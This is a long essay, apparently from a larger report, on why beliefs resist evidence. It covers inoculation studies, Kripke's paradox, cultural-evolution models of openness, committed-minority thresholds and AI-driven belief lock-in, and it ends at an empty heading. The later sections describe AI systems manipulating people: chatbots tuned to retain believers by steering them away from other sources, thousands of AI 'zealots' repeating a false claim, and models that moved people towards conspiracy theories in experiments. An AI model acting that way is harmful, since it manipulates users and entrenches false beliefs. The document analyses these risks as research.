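In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could be protected against persuasion much as a vaccine protects them against a disease, a process he called inoculation. They first hear a weakened form of an argument, together with a rebuttal, and are then better prepared for the full-strength version.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 with beliefs that their students had probably never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a scale of 1 to 15, students who read no attack on these beliefs rated them at nearly 13. Reading an essay that attacked them brought ratings below 7. Students who first read arguments in favour of the beliefs did little better, at just above 7, but those who first read some objections and rebuttals stayed just above 10. People who have only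 heard one side of a question may be easy to persuade, even when they feel sure.

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis and found a moderate average effect: inoculated people were 0.43 standard deviations more resistant than people with no preparation. The average inoculated person would therefore be more resistant than about two-thirds of unprepared people. Resistance seemed to fall after two weeks, though that drop could have been due to chance.

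Recent trials mostly teach people to recognise manipulative techniques, since nobody can rebut every false claim in advance. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2022 that short videos, shown as advertisements on YouTube, improved viewers' recognition of such techniques by about 5% on average when viewers were tested within a day. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found in 2021 that the effect of an educational game about fake news lasted at least three months if players were tested repeatedly. Without the repeated tests, which probably worked like booster doses, the effect faded within two months.

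People can become more resistant to persuasion without becoming better judges of what is true. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on games that train people to spot misinformation. They concluded that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling them apart.

Inoculation can also protect false beliefs. Someone who believes that a cure for cancer is being hidden might say to a friend, "They'll tell you that cancer is hundreds of different diseases, because that's what they always say." When the friend later hears this argument, the strongest one against the claim, it will seem familiar and already answered. Begby compares this tactic, evidential preemption, to inoculation. In a 2013 experiment, John Banas and Gregory Miller inoculated people against a film that blamed the American government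 for the attacks of 11 September. The inoculation was less effective for those they had first warned about inoculation itself.

### Kripke's puzzle about ignoring evidence

People often defend a refusal to listen by saying they already know the answer. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a paradox about knowledge, which Gilbert Harman published in *Thought* (1973). Suppose an oncologist knows p, the claim that nobody is hiding a cure for cancer.

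1. The oncologist knows p.
2. People can know only what is true, so p is true.
3. Evidence against a true claim points the wrong way, so any evidence against p is misleading.
4. The oncologist can follow this reasoning, so she knows that any evidence against p is misleading.
5. People may disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
6. She may therefore disregard all future evidence against p.

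Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion lets anyone who knows something ignore all evidence against it. Harman replies that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the oncologist sees what appear to be a drug company's secret records of a successful cure. The records may be forged, and p may still be true. But until she can explain them, her grounds for p may no longer be good enough for knowledge. If so, the first step fails, and she can't use the argument to dismiss the records.

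Kripke pointed out that this doesn't stop a dogmatist who acts early. Before any records appear, the oncologist still knows p and can infer that any that count against p will be misleading. She could decide today never to open such files, and so never see the evidence that would destroy her knowledge.

A rule meant only for people who really know something seems impossible to restrict to them, because people who only think they know will follow it too. A believer in the hidden cure would go through the same six steps with the same confidence and refuse to read anything by an oncologist. If everyone who feels sure follows the rule, it protects false beliefs as firmly as true ones.

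Harman's reply also assumes that evidence can still reduce the oncologist's confidence. With Bayes' rule, this is impossible for a belief held with probability 1. In its full form, with H for the belief and E for the evidence, the rule is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and the second term in the denominator disappears. The fraction is then 1, however badly the evidence fits the belief. The exception is evidence that the belief rules out completely, which makes the fraction zero divided by zero, and so undefined.

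Evidence can weaken any belief held with less than certainty. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure of a belief and meets three independent pieces of evidence, each 20 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. Their confidence falls to 98% after the first, 71% after the second and 11% after the third. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving probability 1 or 0 to anything that logic doesn't settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

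A person can be immovable without being certain. The second listener in the table of denials is only 60% sure that a cure is being hidden, but expects oncologists to deny it whether or not it's true, so no number of their denials will change that 60%.

### When resistance is reasonable

A well-supported belief should survive bad arguments. A short algebraic "proof" that 1 equals 2 usually contains a hidden division by zero, and a reader is right to reject the conclusion before finding the mistake. Likewise, an oncologist who receives a pamphlet about a miracle remedy does not need to investigate it before continuing a patient's treatment.

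Distrust of outsiders can also be reasonable. Nguyen says that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people around them were corrupt and out to undermine their true beliefs. This attitude closely resembles an echo chamber member's, but here it fits the facts. Similarly, Boudry says that missing evidence counts more against an alleged plot in a country with a free press than in a dictatorship, where the authorities can silence witnesses.

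People can also hold a true belief while being closed to evidence. Someone might reject the hidden-cure claim because they think anyone who criticises a drug company is a crank. They would be right about the cure, but the same reasoning would have led them to dismiss the first reports of the Mediator affair, the French drug scandal. Simion argues in *Resistance to Evidence* that people are obliged to form and revise beliefs in line with the evidence available to them, unless something defeats that evidence. This obligation applies even when their conclusion is true.

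#### A test

One test for a closed mind is whether the person would respond differently to challenges if the belief were false. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. The first test is easier to apply than Nozick's condition, because one can ask a person in advance what would change their mind and later see whether it does.

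An oncologist who rejects the hidden-cure claim could name evidence she would expect if it were true, such as leaked trial data, unexplained recoveries among the families of company executives, or a rival firm selling the drug. She would take any of these seriously, so her response depends on the facts. A believer who explains denials, silence and failed searches by the same cover-up has a sealed belief, because he would respond the same way whether or not a cure existed.

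The gunman at the pizzeria and the forum members held the same false belief, but he seems to have passed the test. He went to look, found nothing and stopped. What he found made no difference to the forum members. The test therefore applies to how a person holds a belief, so two people with the same belief can get different results.

A belief that no evidence could change may still be true, and one that responds to evidence may be false if the evidence is misleading. It is also hard to tell from a single reply which kind of belief someone holds. A reader who dismisses a false proof sounds at first like a dogmatist, and the difference appears only when somebody asks them to check the algebra. An opponent of the Nazis could ignore every German newspaper and still be responsive to evidence, provided that they took account of foreign reports and what happened to their neighbours.

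It can also be unclear what the world would be like if the belief were false. A tiny conspiracy might leave almost no evidence, so even a fair-minded person would respond as if it did not exist. That person should be less confident in ruling out a tiny conspiracy than a large one. Passing the test is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much more likely the person would be to change their mind if the belief were false than if it were true.

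### Believers who changed their minds

In experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, including among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. This suggests that most conspiracy believers do not hold sealed beliefs, which argument would hardly affect.

This is strong evidence that people can change their minds even when their theory can explain away any objection. Conspiracy theorists can always blame a cover-up, but many don't when someone answers their actual reasons. The evidence also casts doubt on Nguyen's claim that exposure to outside information has no effect on members of echo chambers, and on his suggestion that escape may require rebuilding one's whole system of beliefs. Previous attempts at persuasion may have failed partly because they were too general.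 A pamphlet can't respond to a parent's story about a particular hospital, but an AI model can.

The result still doesn't rule out that some people are closed to persuasion. The participants had agreed to a conversation, and the most hostile believers may never do so. Some participants probably did not belong to any group that punished doubt, and those who did could talk in private. They may also have found a model easier to trust than a doctor or journalist, whom their group had already taught them to dismiss. Members of an echo chamber could learn to dismiss AI systems too, since large companies make them. Belief also fell by only a fifth, so many participants may have become less sure without giving up the belief.

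Changing one's mind in a conversation is also weaker evidence of an open mind than it looks. In the later experiments by Costello and colleagues, AI models moved undecided people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. A person who follows whichever side argues more fluently is no more responsive to the truth than a person whom no argument can move.

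## Whether selection favours beliefs that resist persuasion

A belief that is hard to argue people out of can still be rare. Distrust of outsiders or fear of losing friends may stop people from giving up a belief, but the belief becomes common only if that gain in retention outweighs any loss of new converts. Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru (2006), in *Cultural evolution developing its own rules*, studied the more basic question of what happens if people learn from one another how willing to be to learn from others. In their model, culture alone, with no inborn preference, produces people who are hard to influence and good at influencing others.

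### Why reluctance to copy accumulates

Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *Regulatory Traits in Cultural Evolution*, describe the simplest version. Each of a hundred simulated people has a single trait, openness, which is the probability of copying whoever they meet. In every round each person meets someone at random, and the only thing to copy is the other person's openness. Openness values start spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person has a 1% chance per round of switching to a new random value. Average openness soon falls almost to zero.

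For example, suppose half the population has an openness of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. In the open half, 80% copy someone, and half of those copy a closed person, so 20% of the whole population goes from open to closed. In the closed half, only 20% copy someone, and half of those copy an open person, so 5% of the population goes from closed to open. The open share drops from 50% to 35% in one round, although nobody prefers to be closed and closed people are no better at influencing others.

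The same reasoning works for any number of groups. A group with openness p keeps the 1 − p of its members who copy nobody. It also wins its proportional share of all the copying that takes place, which adds P per member, where P is the population's average openness. The group's share is therefore multiplied by 1 − p + P, so groups less open than average grow and the rest shrink. Working out the new average gives a simple rule:

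ΔP = −Var(p)

Each round, average openness falls by the variance in openness. In the example, the variance is 0.09, so the average falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The fall stops only when everyone is equally open or when enough new open people arrive to offset it. In the Price equation, this is pure selection, since people copy openness without changing it.

Acerbi and colleagues call a trait "regulatory" if people learn it from others and it then affects what they learn next. Parents who teach their children to listen to schoolteachers pass on a regulatory trait. The researchers simulated one that sets how many people a learner will consider copying, from 1 to 100. It fell towards 1 because someone who listens to few people rarely meets one who could change that habit. They suggest this could at least reinforce a preference for learning from one's own group, but they don't claim it explains such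 preferences. An echo chamber's distrust of outsiders is a similar habit.

Regulatory traits do not always settle at one extreme. When the simulated people could learn to be conformists, who copy common behaviour, or anti-conformists, who copy rare behaviour, the mix kept oscillating. Selection for reluctance can also work against a popular idea. In a model of fashions, a liking for some new thing spreads because influential people happen to have it. Once the thing is common, people who dislike it have the advantage of being hard to influence, so the liking fades, and soon the thing does too.

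### Keeping people and winning them

In the 2006 model, people differ in openness, p, and persuasiveness, q. An observer copies someone with a probability equal to the observer's openness times the other person's persuasiveness. Ghirlanda and colleagues thought the results were too extreme, since real people neither reject everything new nor persuade everyone. Julian Xue and Andre Costopoulos addressed this problem in a comment, *The Evitable Route to Zealotry* (2010).

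In *The Sometimes Evitable Route to Conservatism and Persuasiveness*, Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues summarise and reply to Xue and Costopoulos's comment. Xue and Costopoulos first added copying errors, let people change only a little in each encounter, and placed them in a spatial structure. Openness and persuasiveness still ended up within about 0.1 of the original values. Xue and Costopoulos then gave each person another cultural attribute, such as a custom, whose spread depended on both traits. When people changed little in each encounter, persuasiveness no longer rose to high levels, and several versions of the attribute survived.

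The reply concedes the point about persuasiveness and explains it with a short calculation. Take a person with openness p and persuasiveness q, in a population with averages P and Q. This person keeps those traits for 1/(pQ) encounters on average, and others copy them with probability Pq at each one. The expected number of copies is:

Pq / (pQ) = (P/p) × (q/Q)

If average persuasiveness and average openness are both 0.5, someone average in both produces one copy. Raising persuasiveness to its maximum of 1 doubles that, while lowering openness to 0.05 multiplies it by ten, and the gain grows without limit as openness approaches zero. Openness therefore falls faster than persuasiveness rises, and once few people copy anyone, persuasiveness has little chance to spread. The two-idea model has the same asymmetry between d and b.

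The formula leaves out death, which limits how long anyone can keep a trait. With these averages and a hundred encounters in a lifetime, someone who never copies anybody will be copied about 25 times. That is still a large advantage over the average person, who is copied about once.

Ghirlanda and colleagues also reran the simulations to see why variety had survived, and found that it did so only when adopting someone else's attribute reset a person's openness to a random value. People who adopt things are mostly open, so the reset usually makes them less open than before. The population becomes even more closed than in the original model, and variety lasts because hardly anyone changes. Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that such a reset may fit a religious conversion better than a change of clothes. In the manuscript version, *Reply to Xue & Costopoulos*, they add that a population, simulated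 or real, avoids becoming completely closed only to the extent that completely closed people never appear. This claim is too strong for real life, where a person who ignored everyone would not learn which mushrooms are poisonous. The model includes no such disadvantage.

Suppose the hidden-cure claim comes with a warning that doctors and cancer charities lie, and the warning halves believers' openness to other views on the subject. By the formula, the claim then produces twice as many copies, as long as it convinces people as well as before. If the warning also makes the claim sound cranky and cuts its persuasiveness by a third, the claim produces only 1.33 times as many copies as it would without the warning. If the warning cuts persuasiveness by more than half, the claim would spread better without it. Selection therefore favours a resistant belief only if its defences don't put off too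 many newcomers, and how many they put off cannot be worked out from the model.

### When closing early is a disadvantage

Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009), in *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism*, looked for something that would keep people open to persuasion. They proposed that people need to learn before anyone will copy them, so a person who becomes closed to persuasion too early may have nothing others want to copy.

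#### Four types of people

Model 1 shows why this is not enough by itself. Each person is either open (O) or closed (C), and either influential (E, for "effective") or not (I). Copying can happen only when an open person meets an influential one. It succeeds with probability p_adopt, and the learner then takes one of the other person's two traits at random. Everyone is born open and without influence (OI).

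- A newborn who copies from a closed, influential person (CE) becomes influential but stays open (OE), or closes without ever becoming influential (CI), with equal chances.
- A newborn who copies from an open, influential person (OE) either becomes influential or does not change.
- An open, influential person (OE) who copies the closed attitude becomes closed and influential (CE).
- Closed people never change again, and those without influence pass nothing on.

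In a model by Acerbi and colleagues with 100 encounters in a lifetime and an adoption probability of 0.5, 46% of people end up closed and influential and only 4% open and influential. An open, influential person picks up the closed attitude from someone else after about eight encounters on average. They then stay closed until they die, so the closed stage lasts about twelve times as long as the open one.

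A balance between arrivals and deaths gives the 4%. Each open, influential person turns into a closed one with probability p_adopt/2 at each meeting with a closed, influential person. Closed, influential people die at a rate of 1/τ per encounter, where τ is the number of encounters in a lifetime. The two rates balance when the share of open, influential people is:

OE = 2 / (τ × p_adopt) = 2 / (100 × 0.5) = 4%

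The other balances make the two open types equally common, and the two closed types too, so CE is 50% − 4%, or 46%. The paper gives a different formula, 1/(τ × p_adopt), for the share of influential people who are open. This formula gives 2% with these numbers, but the 46% and 4% that Acerbi and colleagues report give 8%, so the formula seems to lack a factor of 4.

The same equations show what happens when copying is harder or easier, again with 100 encounters per life.

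| Adoption probability | Open, influential | Open, not influential | Closed, influential | Closed, not influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 46% | 46% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 48% | 48% |

The more easily people learn, the more of them become closed to persuasion. If τ × p_adopt is below 4, the closed attitude can't spread, because open people rarely become influential and then copy a closed person before they die.

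#### Many things to learn

Model 2 replaces the two either/or traits with M pairs, each made up of a feature and a preference for that feature. Features might be opinions, clothes or ways of playing music, and both numbers in a pair lie between 0 and 1. The probability that an observer o copies a person m is the average, over all pairs, of the observer's preference times the other person's feature:

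P_om = (1/M) × Σ p_oi × q_mi

For example, an observer with preferences 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 who meets someone with features 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4 copies with probability (0.72 + 0.20 + 0.20)/3, or about 37%. An observer who decides to copy then adopts each of the other person's features and preferences with probability p_adopt. People can therefore pick up things they don't particularly like, as fans copy a pop star's clothes because they admire the music. Being closed here means having low preferences for everything, and so hardly copying anybody.

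Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 people for 10,000 steps, with small random changes to features and preferences. Each person had one encounter per step and a 1% chance of dying. Newborns had the highest possible preferences and no features, so they were eager to copy but nobody copied them.

The people who pass on their traits most have many attractive features, which make others copy them, and low preferences, which stop them from changing. But a person has to stay open to collect those features, so the outcome depends on how long collecting them takes. If copying is very efficient, a newborn who copies one older person takes over most of that person's features and low preferences, and becomes influential and closed within a few encounters. If learning takes many encounters, people who stay open longer collect more features, so others copy them more and pick up their openness too.

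With ten pairs, openness survived at an adoption probability of 0.25 but collapsed at 0.5. With fifty pairs, it survived even when copying was extremely efficient.

| Efficiency of copying | Few things to learn | A medium number | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Open, not influential | Open, not influential | Open, not influential |
| Medium | Closed, influential | Open, influential | Open, influential |
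| High | Closed, influential | Closed, influential | Open, influential |

"Population openness" in the paper's graphs is the probability that a randomly chosen observer copies a randomly chosen person, so it depends on how much people have to offer as well as on how willing others are to copy. With ten pairs and an adoption probability of 0.05, it fell quickly to a low level even though individuals were still willing to copy, because they had little to copy from each other. If everyone had the highest preferences and no features, the measure would be zero.

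#### How well the models fit real people

Some evidence on personality fits the 2009 model. In long-term studies, people score lower on openness to experience as they grow older, and their personalities change more between 30 and 50 than between 50 and 70. The model produces the same slowdown because people who become less open learn less that could change them further. Acerbi and colleagues add that working memory and reasoning speed decline fairly steadily with age, so mental decline alone would not predict a slowdown. But steady jobs, children and settled friendships could also explain the pattern, and none of these studies shows that people learn closedness from others. The model also implies that small societies, which can maintain less culture, should be more closed. Acerbi and colleagues knew of no data that directly tested the model's predictions about repertoire size and copying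 efficiency.

Laboratory work gives some indirect support for the idea that selection favours reluctance to change. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* reports that when people in experiments can copy others, try something new or carry on as before, most carry on as before, and that researchers have struggled to explain why. Selection for reluctance may be the reason, or people may trust what has already worked for them.

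A separate simulation, *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016), also found selection against time spent learning, among bundles of ideas that controlled their holders' behaviour. But bundles with no social learning never spread, so most kept at least a little. This limits how closed to other people's ideas holders can become, whereas the 2006 model has no such limit.

### What AI could change

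None of these papers discusses AI, so applying their equations to it is an extrapolation. The extrapolation involves three changes, whose effects do not all go in the same direction.

AI systems may make copying more efficient, since they can produce arguments much faster than people. In both 2009 models, raising p_adopt favours closure, provided the learner picks up an attitude to other sources along with the claims. A chatbot that explains cancer treatment and also warns its users against every hospital would meet this condition, but one that only explains the treatment would not.

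AI systems also give people far more to learn. In Model 2, a larger stock of things to learn favours openness, but only because people must learn much of it before others will copy them. Someone who asks an AI to write posts can sound informed without having learned much, so AI could shorten the learning period even while the stock grows. Openness would then lose the advantage that a large stock gives it.

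The third change is that AI speakers need no learning period. In Model 1, a person becomes influential only by copying an influential person, and many people close before that happens. A language model can persuade readers from the day of its release.

The effect of such speakers in Model 1 depends on what they pass on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 100 encounters in a lifetime, that one in five is with an influential AI speaker that passes on the closed attitude, and that the adoption probability is 3%. Without the AI speakers, the closed attitude would die out, because 100 × 0.03 is 3, below the threshold of 4. With them, about 29% of people end up closed. But if the adoption probability is 50% and the AI speakers all encourage openness, the open share rises only from 8% to 8.5%, because most people have already stopped listening to anyone, including the AI.

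This asymmetry depends on the assumption that someone who has closed never listens again, which is false for most real people. Even entrenched believers shifted their views in the experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. If closed people reopen even occasionally, AI speakers that encourage listening would do better than in the calculation, and those that discourage it would do worse.

The extrapolation also assumes that willingness to listen is a general attitude that people learn from one another, but people can be closed to doctors and open to a favourite radio host. In one of the experiments on conspiracy theories, participants trusted AI slightly more, not less, after a model had misled them. A campaign that tuned its chatbot for retention would gain most if its users kept listening to the chatbot and stopped listening to everyone else. The simulation in which people consider fewer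 and fewer sources comes closest to this, but its remaining sources are random people, whereas a company could arrange to be one of them.

The models also leave out payoffs, inborn tendencies and the fact that people mostly talk to those they know. A closed person in Model 1 is fixed for life, but an AI system's operator can change what the system passes on. The calculation with constant AI speakers therefore describes the case where the operator does nothing about the problem.

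Truth does not appear in any of these models. A feature in Model 2 is attractive or not, and nobody gains or loses by holding a false one. The young learn from influential closed people and keep what they learn, whether it is that cancer is many diseases or that a cure is being hidden. Closure can also protect a true belief held by a minority, since variety lasted longest in the simulations where hardly anyone changed. But closed people can no longer learn from others that they are wrong, so they can correct a false belief only through what they find out for themselves.

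Researchers could test the assumption on which the extrapolation depends most. They could have some participants talk to a persuasive model and others to a neutral one, then give everyone a message on the same subject from an unrelated source and see whether the first group was less willing to read it or less persuaded by it. They could then have the participants talk to friends, and test whether the friends had also become less willing to read such messages.

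## Whether a belief could become permanent

People who have stopped listening to others may keep a false belief for life, but that doesn't make the belief permanent. A belief can be permanent in one person or in a whole population, and "permanent" can mean that it never ends or only that it lasts a very long time.

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. A belief is an absorbing state for a person if the chance that they will give it up is exactly zero, whatever happens later. For a population, universal belief is absorbing if nothing can bring an alternative back. A belief is permanent for practical purposes if we should expect it to last far longer than anyone can plan for, perhaps thousands of years, even though it could end.

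Most mathematical models of opinion treat consensus as permanent once reached (an "absorbing state"), according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), but small shocks often break real consensus. Attitudes to unmarried couples living together, same-sex relationships and drugs have all changed within a few decades.

### What a small leak does

If each holder of a belief has the same small chance, ε, of giving it up each year, and nobody who gives it up takes it up again, the share of the original holders who still have it after t years is (1 − ε)^t.

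| Yearly chance of leaving | Half the holders are gone after | Share left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% |

If holders have a constant chance of leaving a belief each year, however small, the share who still hold it falls towards zero, so the belief is not an absorbing state. But if that chance shrinks fast enough, some holders may keep the belief for ever. If it is 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, about 81% of holders never leave. If it shrinks more slowly, to 5% in the second year, 3.3% in the third, 2.5% in the fourth and so on, everyone leaves eventually, but it takes about 530 years for half of them to do so. The real chance of leaving may well shrink over time, since the effects of AI persuasion faded quickly in the first month and more slowly afterwards.

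People leave a belief for several reasons, and the chances add up. Suppose one reason leads 1% of holders to leave each year and four others lead 0.1% each. Half the holders are then gone after 49 years. Removing the four smaller reasons extends this to only 69 years, while removing the largest extends it to 173. Anyone who argues that AI could make a belief permanent therefore has to address every reason people leave, above all the largest.

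A belief can also outlast its holders, because new people join as others leave. Unanimity is much harder to maintain. If a thousand people share a belief and each has a 1% chance of dropping it in a given year, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. So for a large population, the realistic question is whether a belief can stay dominant for ever.

### Why perfect retention is not enough

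Suppose that nobody ever gives up the hidden-cure claim, that adult life lasts 60 years on average, and that every new adult starts without the claim. With the spread rate b counted per year, and death as the only way to lose a holder, the two-idea model reduces to one equation for p, the share of people who hold the claim:

dp/dt = b·p·(1 − p) − p/60

The share stops changing when p = 1 − 1/(60b). If b is 0.05, the claim settles at about 67% of people. If b is below 1/60, each holder wins over fewer than one other person in a lifetime, and the claim dies out even if everyone holds it at the start. With b at 0.01, the share falls to 45% after 60 years, 30% after 100 and 1.5% after 500.

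Upbringing can close most of this gap. If nine in ten children of holders believe the claim as adults, only a tenth of the loss through death remains. With b at 0.05, the share of people who believe it then settles at 97%. If holders gained no other recruits, their number would halve in about 416 years. Universal belief becomes absorbing only if all holders' children take up the claim and nobody drops it. Few real groups come close, and even the Jehovah's Witnesses lose most of the Americans they raise.

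### Minorities who never change their minds

A few people who never change their minds may determine what everyone else ends up believing. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) asked how many such people are needed. In their model, each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener already has that opinion, both people keep it and drop the other. If not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed group who hold A and never change.

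If the committed group makes up more than about 10% of the population, everyone soon adopts A, and the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. If the group makes up just under 10%, about 65% of the population goes on holding only B. Random fluctuations will still eventually bring a finite population over to A, but the waiting time grows exponentially with the population's size. If, to use invented numbers, every hundred extra people doubled the wait, a population of 1,100 would take about a thousand times as long as one of 100, and a population of 10,100 would take about 10³⁰ times as long.

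In the model, if 5% of a large population is committed to A, consensus on B is not absorbing, meaning it can eventually break down. But it could last longer than any society has, which would make it permanent in practice.

The 10% figure depends on the model's assumptions. Xie and colleagues chose a model for cases in which changing one's mind has few consequences, so it poorly describes a parent who would lose friends by doubting the hidden cure. They also placed the committed people at random, whereas believers in a conspiracy theory often gather in their own forums. *The Emergence of Consensus* gives thresholds of 10% to 40% when people differ in how committed they are. In the model from *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the committed group needed ranges from a minority to almost half the population.

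The most important assumption is that only one side has committed members. Xie and colleagues mention earlier work by Mobilia and others on "zealots" in the voter model, in which people repeatedly adopt the opinion of someone chosen at random. A short calculation shows what happens when both sides have zealots. Let x and y be the shares of persuadable people who hold the false and the true claim, and let z_F and z_T be the shares of zealots for each. People move to the false claim at the rate y(x + z_F) and to the true one at the rate x(y + z_T). The two flows are equal when:

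x / y = z_F / z_T

If 2% of people are zealots for the hidden cure and 1% are zealots for the truth, the other 97% split on average into about 65% who believe in the cure and 32% who believe the truth, and neither side ever wins everyone over. If only the hidden cure has zealots, everyone else eventually comes to believe in it, however few zealots there are.

An AI system that repeats one claim and never changes its position behaves like a zealot, and an operator can run thousands of such systems. If the threshold depends on the share of conversations rather than the share of people, a campaign could reach it without first convincing anybody. Its opponents could do the same with accurate systems, and in the voter model even a small number of those would prevent a complete takeover.

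### How AI could close the leaks

People who worry about AI persuasion expect believers to use it on themselves. Many might want help staying faithful to a creed they already hold, though hardly anyone would ask a machine to talk them into something absurd. A church or party could supply a chatbot that answers believers' doubts as they arise, chooses their news and teaches their children. Larger movements would have more money and more conversations to learn from, so their tools might improve faster. This could lead to fewer, larger ideologies, with less disagreement inside each.

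This could be harmful even if the number of ideologies doesn't fall, because each ideology's members could become less likely to leave. Suppose four creeds of equal size share a population, and 5% of each creed's members move to another creed every year. Half of a creed's original members will have left after about 14 years. If AI tools cut the rate to 0.1%, that will take about 693 years. The creeds stay the same size in both cases, but in the second hardly anyone changes their mind. Fear could also reduce switching, as parents who worry that a rival creed's chatbot will win over their children may let them use only their own creed's.

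A more cautious view is that the shift will be gradual, because defences will improve too. Epistemic vigilance should protect people in short meetings with strangers. Years of daily conversation with a trusted tutor or companion might have a much larger effect, and none of the persuasion experiments lasted that long. But developers would find it hard to tune for these effects, because they would have to wait years for each result.

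#### Institutions, lifespans and self-modification

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that history has been so changeable partly because people die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, could lead to technologies that remove all three limits.

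For institutions, MacAskill relies on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant world power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in several places. The power could also periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the copies help. If a single copy has a 1% chance of corruption each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If an operator instead keeps five copies that fail independently, and repairs damaged ones every year to match the majority, the constitution is lost only if at least three fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 each year, so the constitution has an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years. A single flaw affecting all five copies would remove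 most of this protection.

The other two limits correspond to terms in the turnover model. If people never aged, a belief would no longer lose holders through death. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. If people could choose the preferences of their children, or of the AI systems they create, upbringing would pass the belief on every time. MacAskill adds that people might one day edit their own minds, so a religious zealot could choose unshakeable certainty. Because evidence cannot weaken complete certainty, the belief would be absorbing for that person unless somebody reversed the edit.

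Finnveden and his co-authors call a feature of the world locked in once the range of ways it might turn out in the long run has become much smaller, even if change is still possible. MacAskill prefers this definition because rulers who could change their minds but never will can also fix the future. He is not confident that any of these technologies will arrive, though he thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI.

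MacAskill's argument is mainly about values, and it is weaker for factual beliefs. A preference for one party over another doesn't have to match any observation. A regime that enforced belief in the hidden cancer cure would have to explain why nobody received it, or claim to have found it and then explain why patients kept dying. MacAskill also expects discoveries to stop causing upheaval once a society has learned nearly everything it can. By then somebody would presumably know the truth about cancer, though most people might still not believe it.

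### A loop between users and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that ordinary use of language models could produce lasting error, even without a ruler or a campaign. Models learn from what people say, people learn from the models, and each may treat its own claims, repeated by the other, as independent evidence.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone measures it repeatedly with random error, so each user would reach the right answer alone. The users also tell the system what they believe, and the system combines the reports and sends back a summary. Each user treats the summary as new evidence, although it already includes that user's own opinion. Let λ₁ be how far the system trusts each user and λ₂ how far each user trusts the system, where 1 means as much as oneself. The group almost certainly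 settles on a wrong value when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which an opinion grows on each trip from the users to the system and back. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, it is exactly 1. If it is 0.9, the echoes die away and beliefs settle on the truth. If it is 1.1, an early measurement counts for about 117 times its proper weight after fifty round trips, while a new one gets only its proper weight, so new evidence no longer matters. With a million users, trust of only 0.001 each way would bring the factor to 1, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each member of a large group less.

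The theorem does not determine how wrong the group will be. Just above the threshold, if a hundred users make independent errors, the early errors mostly cancel out and the final answer should be close to the truth. The result is much worse if users share a misconception, such as the idea that cancer is a single disease. The model also assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking, and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people, work against lock-in, but they leave open whether these would be enough to prevent it.

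In one simulation, 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each played a person with an opinion taken from a debating forum on Reddit. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On one question, whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring, opinions started at both ends of a scale from 0 to 1, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds they clustered around 0.9. All four topics ended near one extreme or the other. But the instructions told the copies how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. Language models can also drift to a common position through retelling alone, so the result may reflect positions the model tends towards anyway, as well as the feedback between the copies and the authority.

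Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in the users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4, but on these subjects it rose among users of GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

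Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and it's weak evidence about belief because people may ask a chatbot for different things after an update without changing their opinions. Variety also falls when people converge on the truth, and it can stay the same while each group's beliefs become harder to change, as in the example of the four creeds.

### What has undone enforced beliefs

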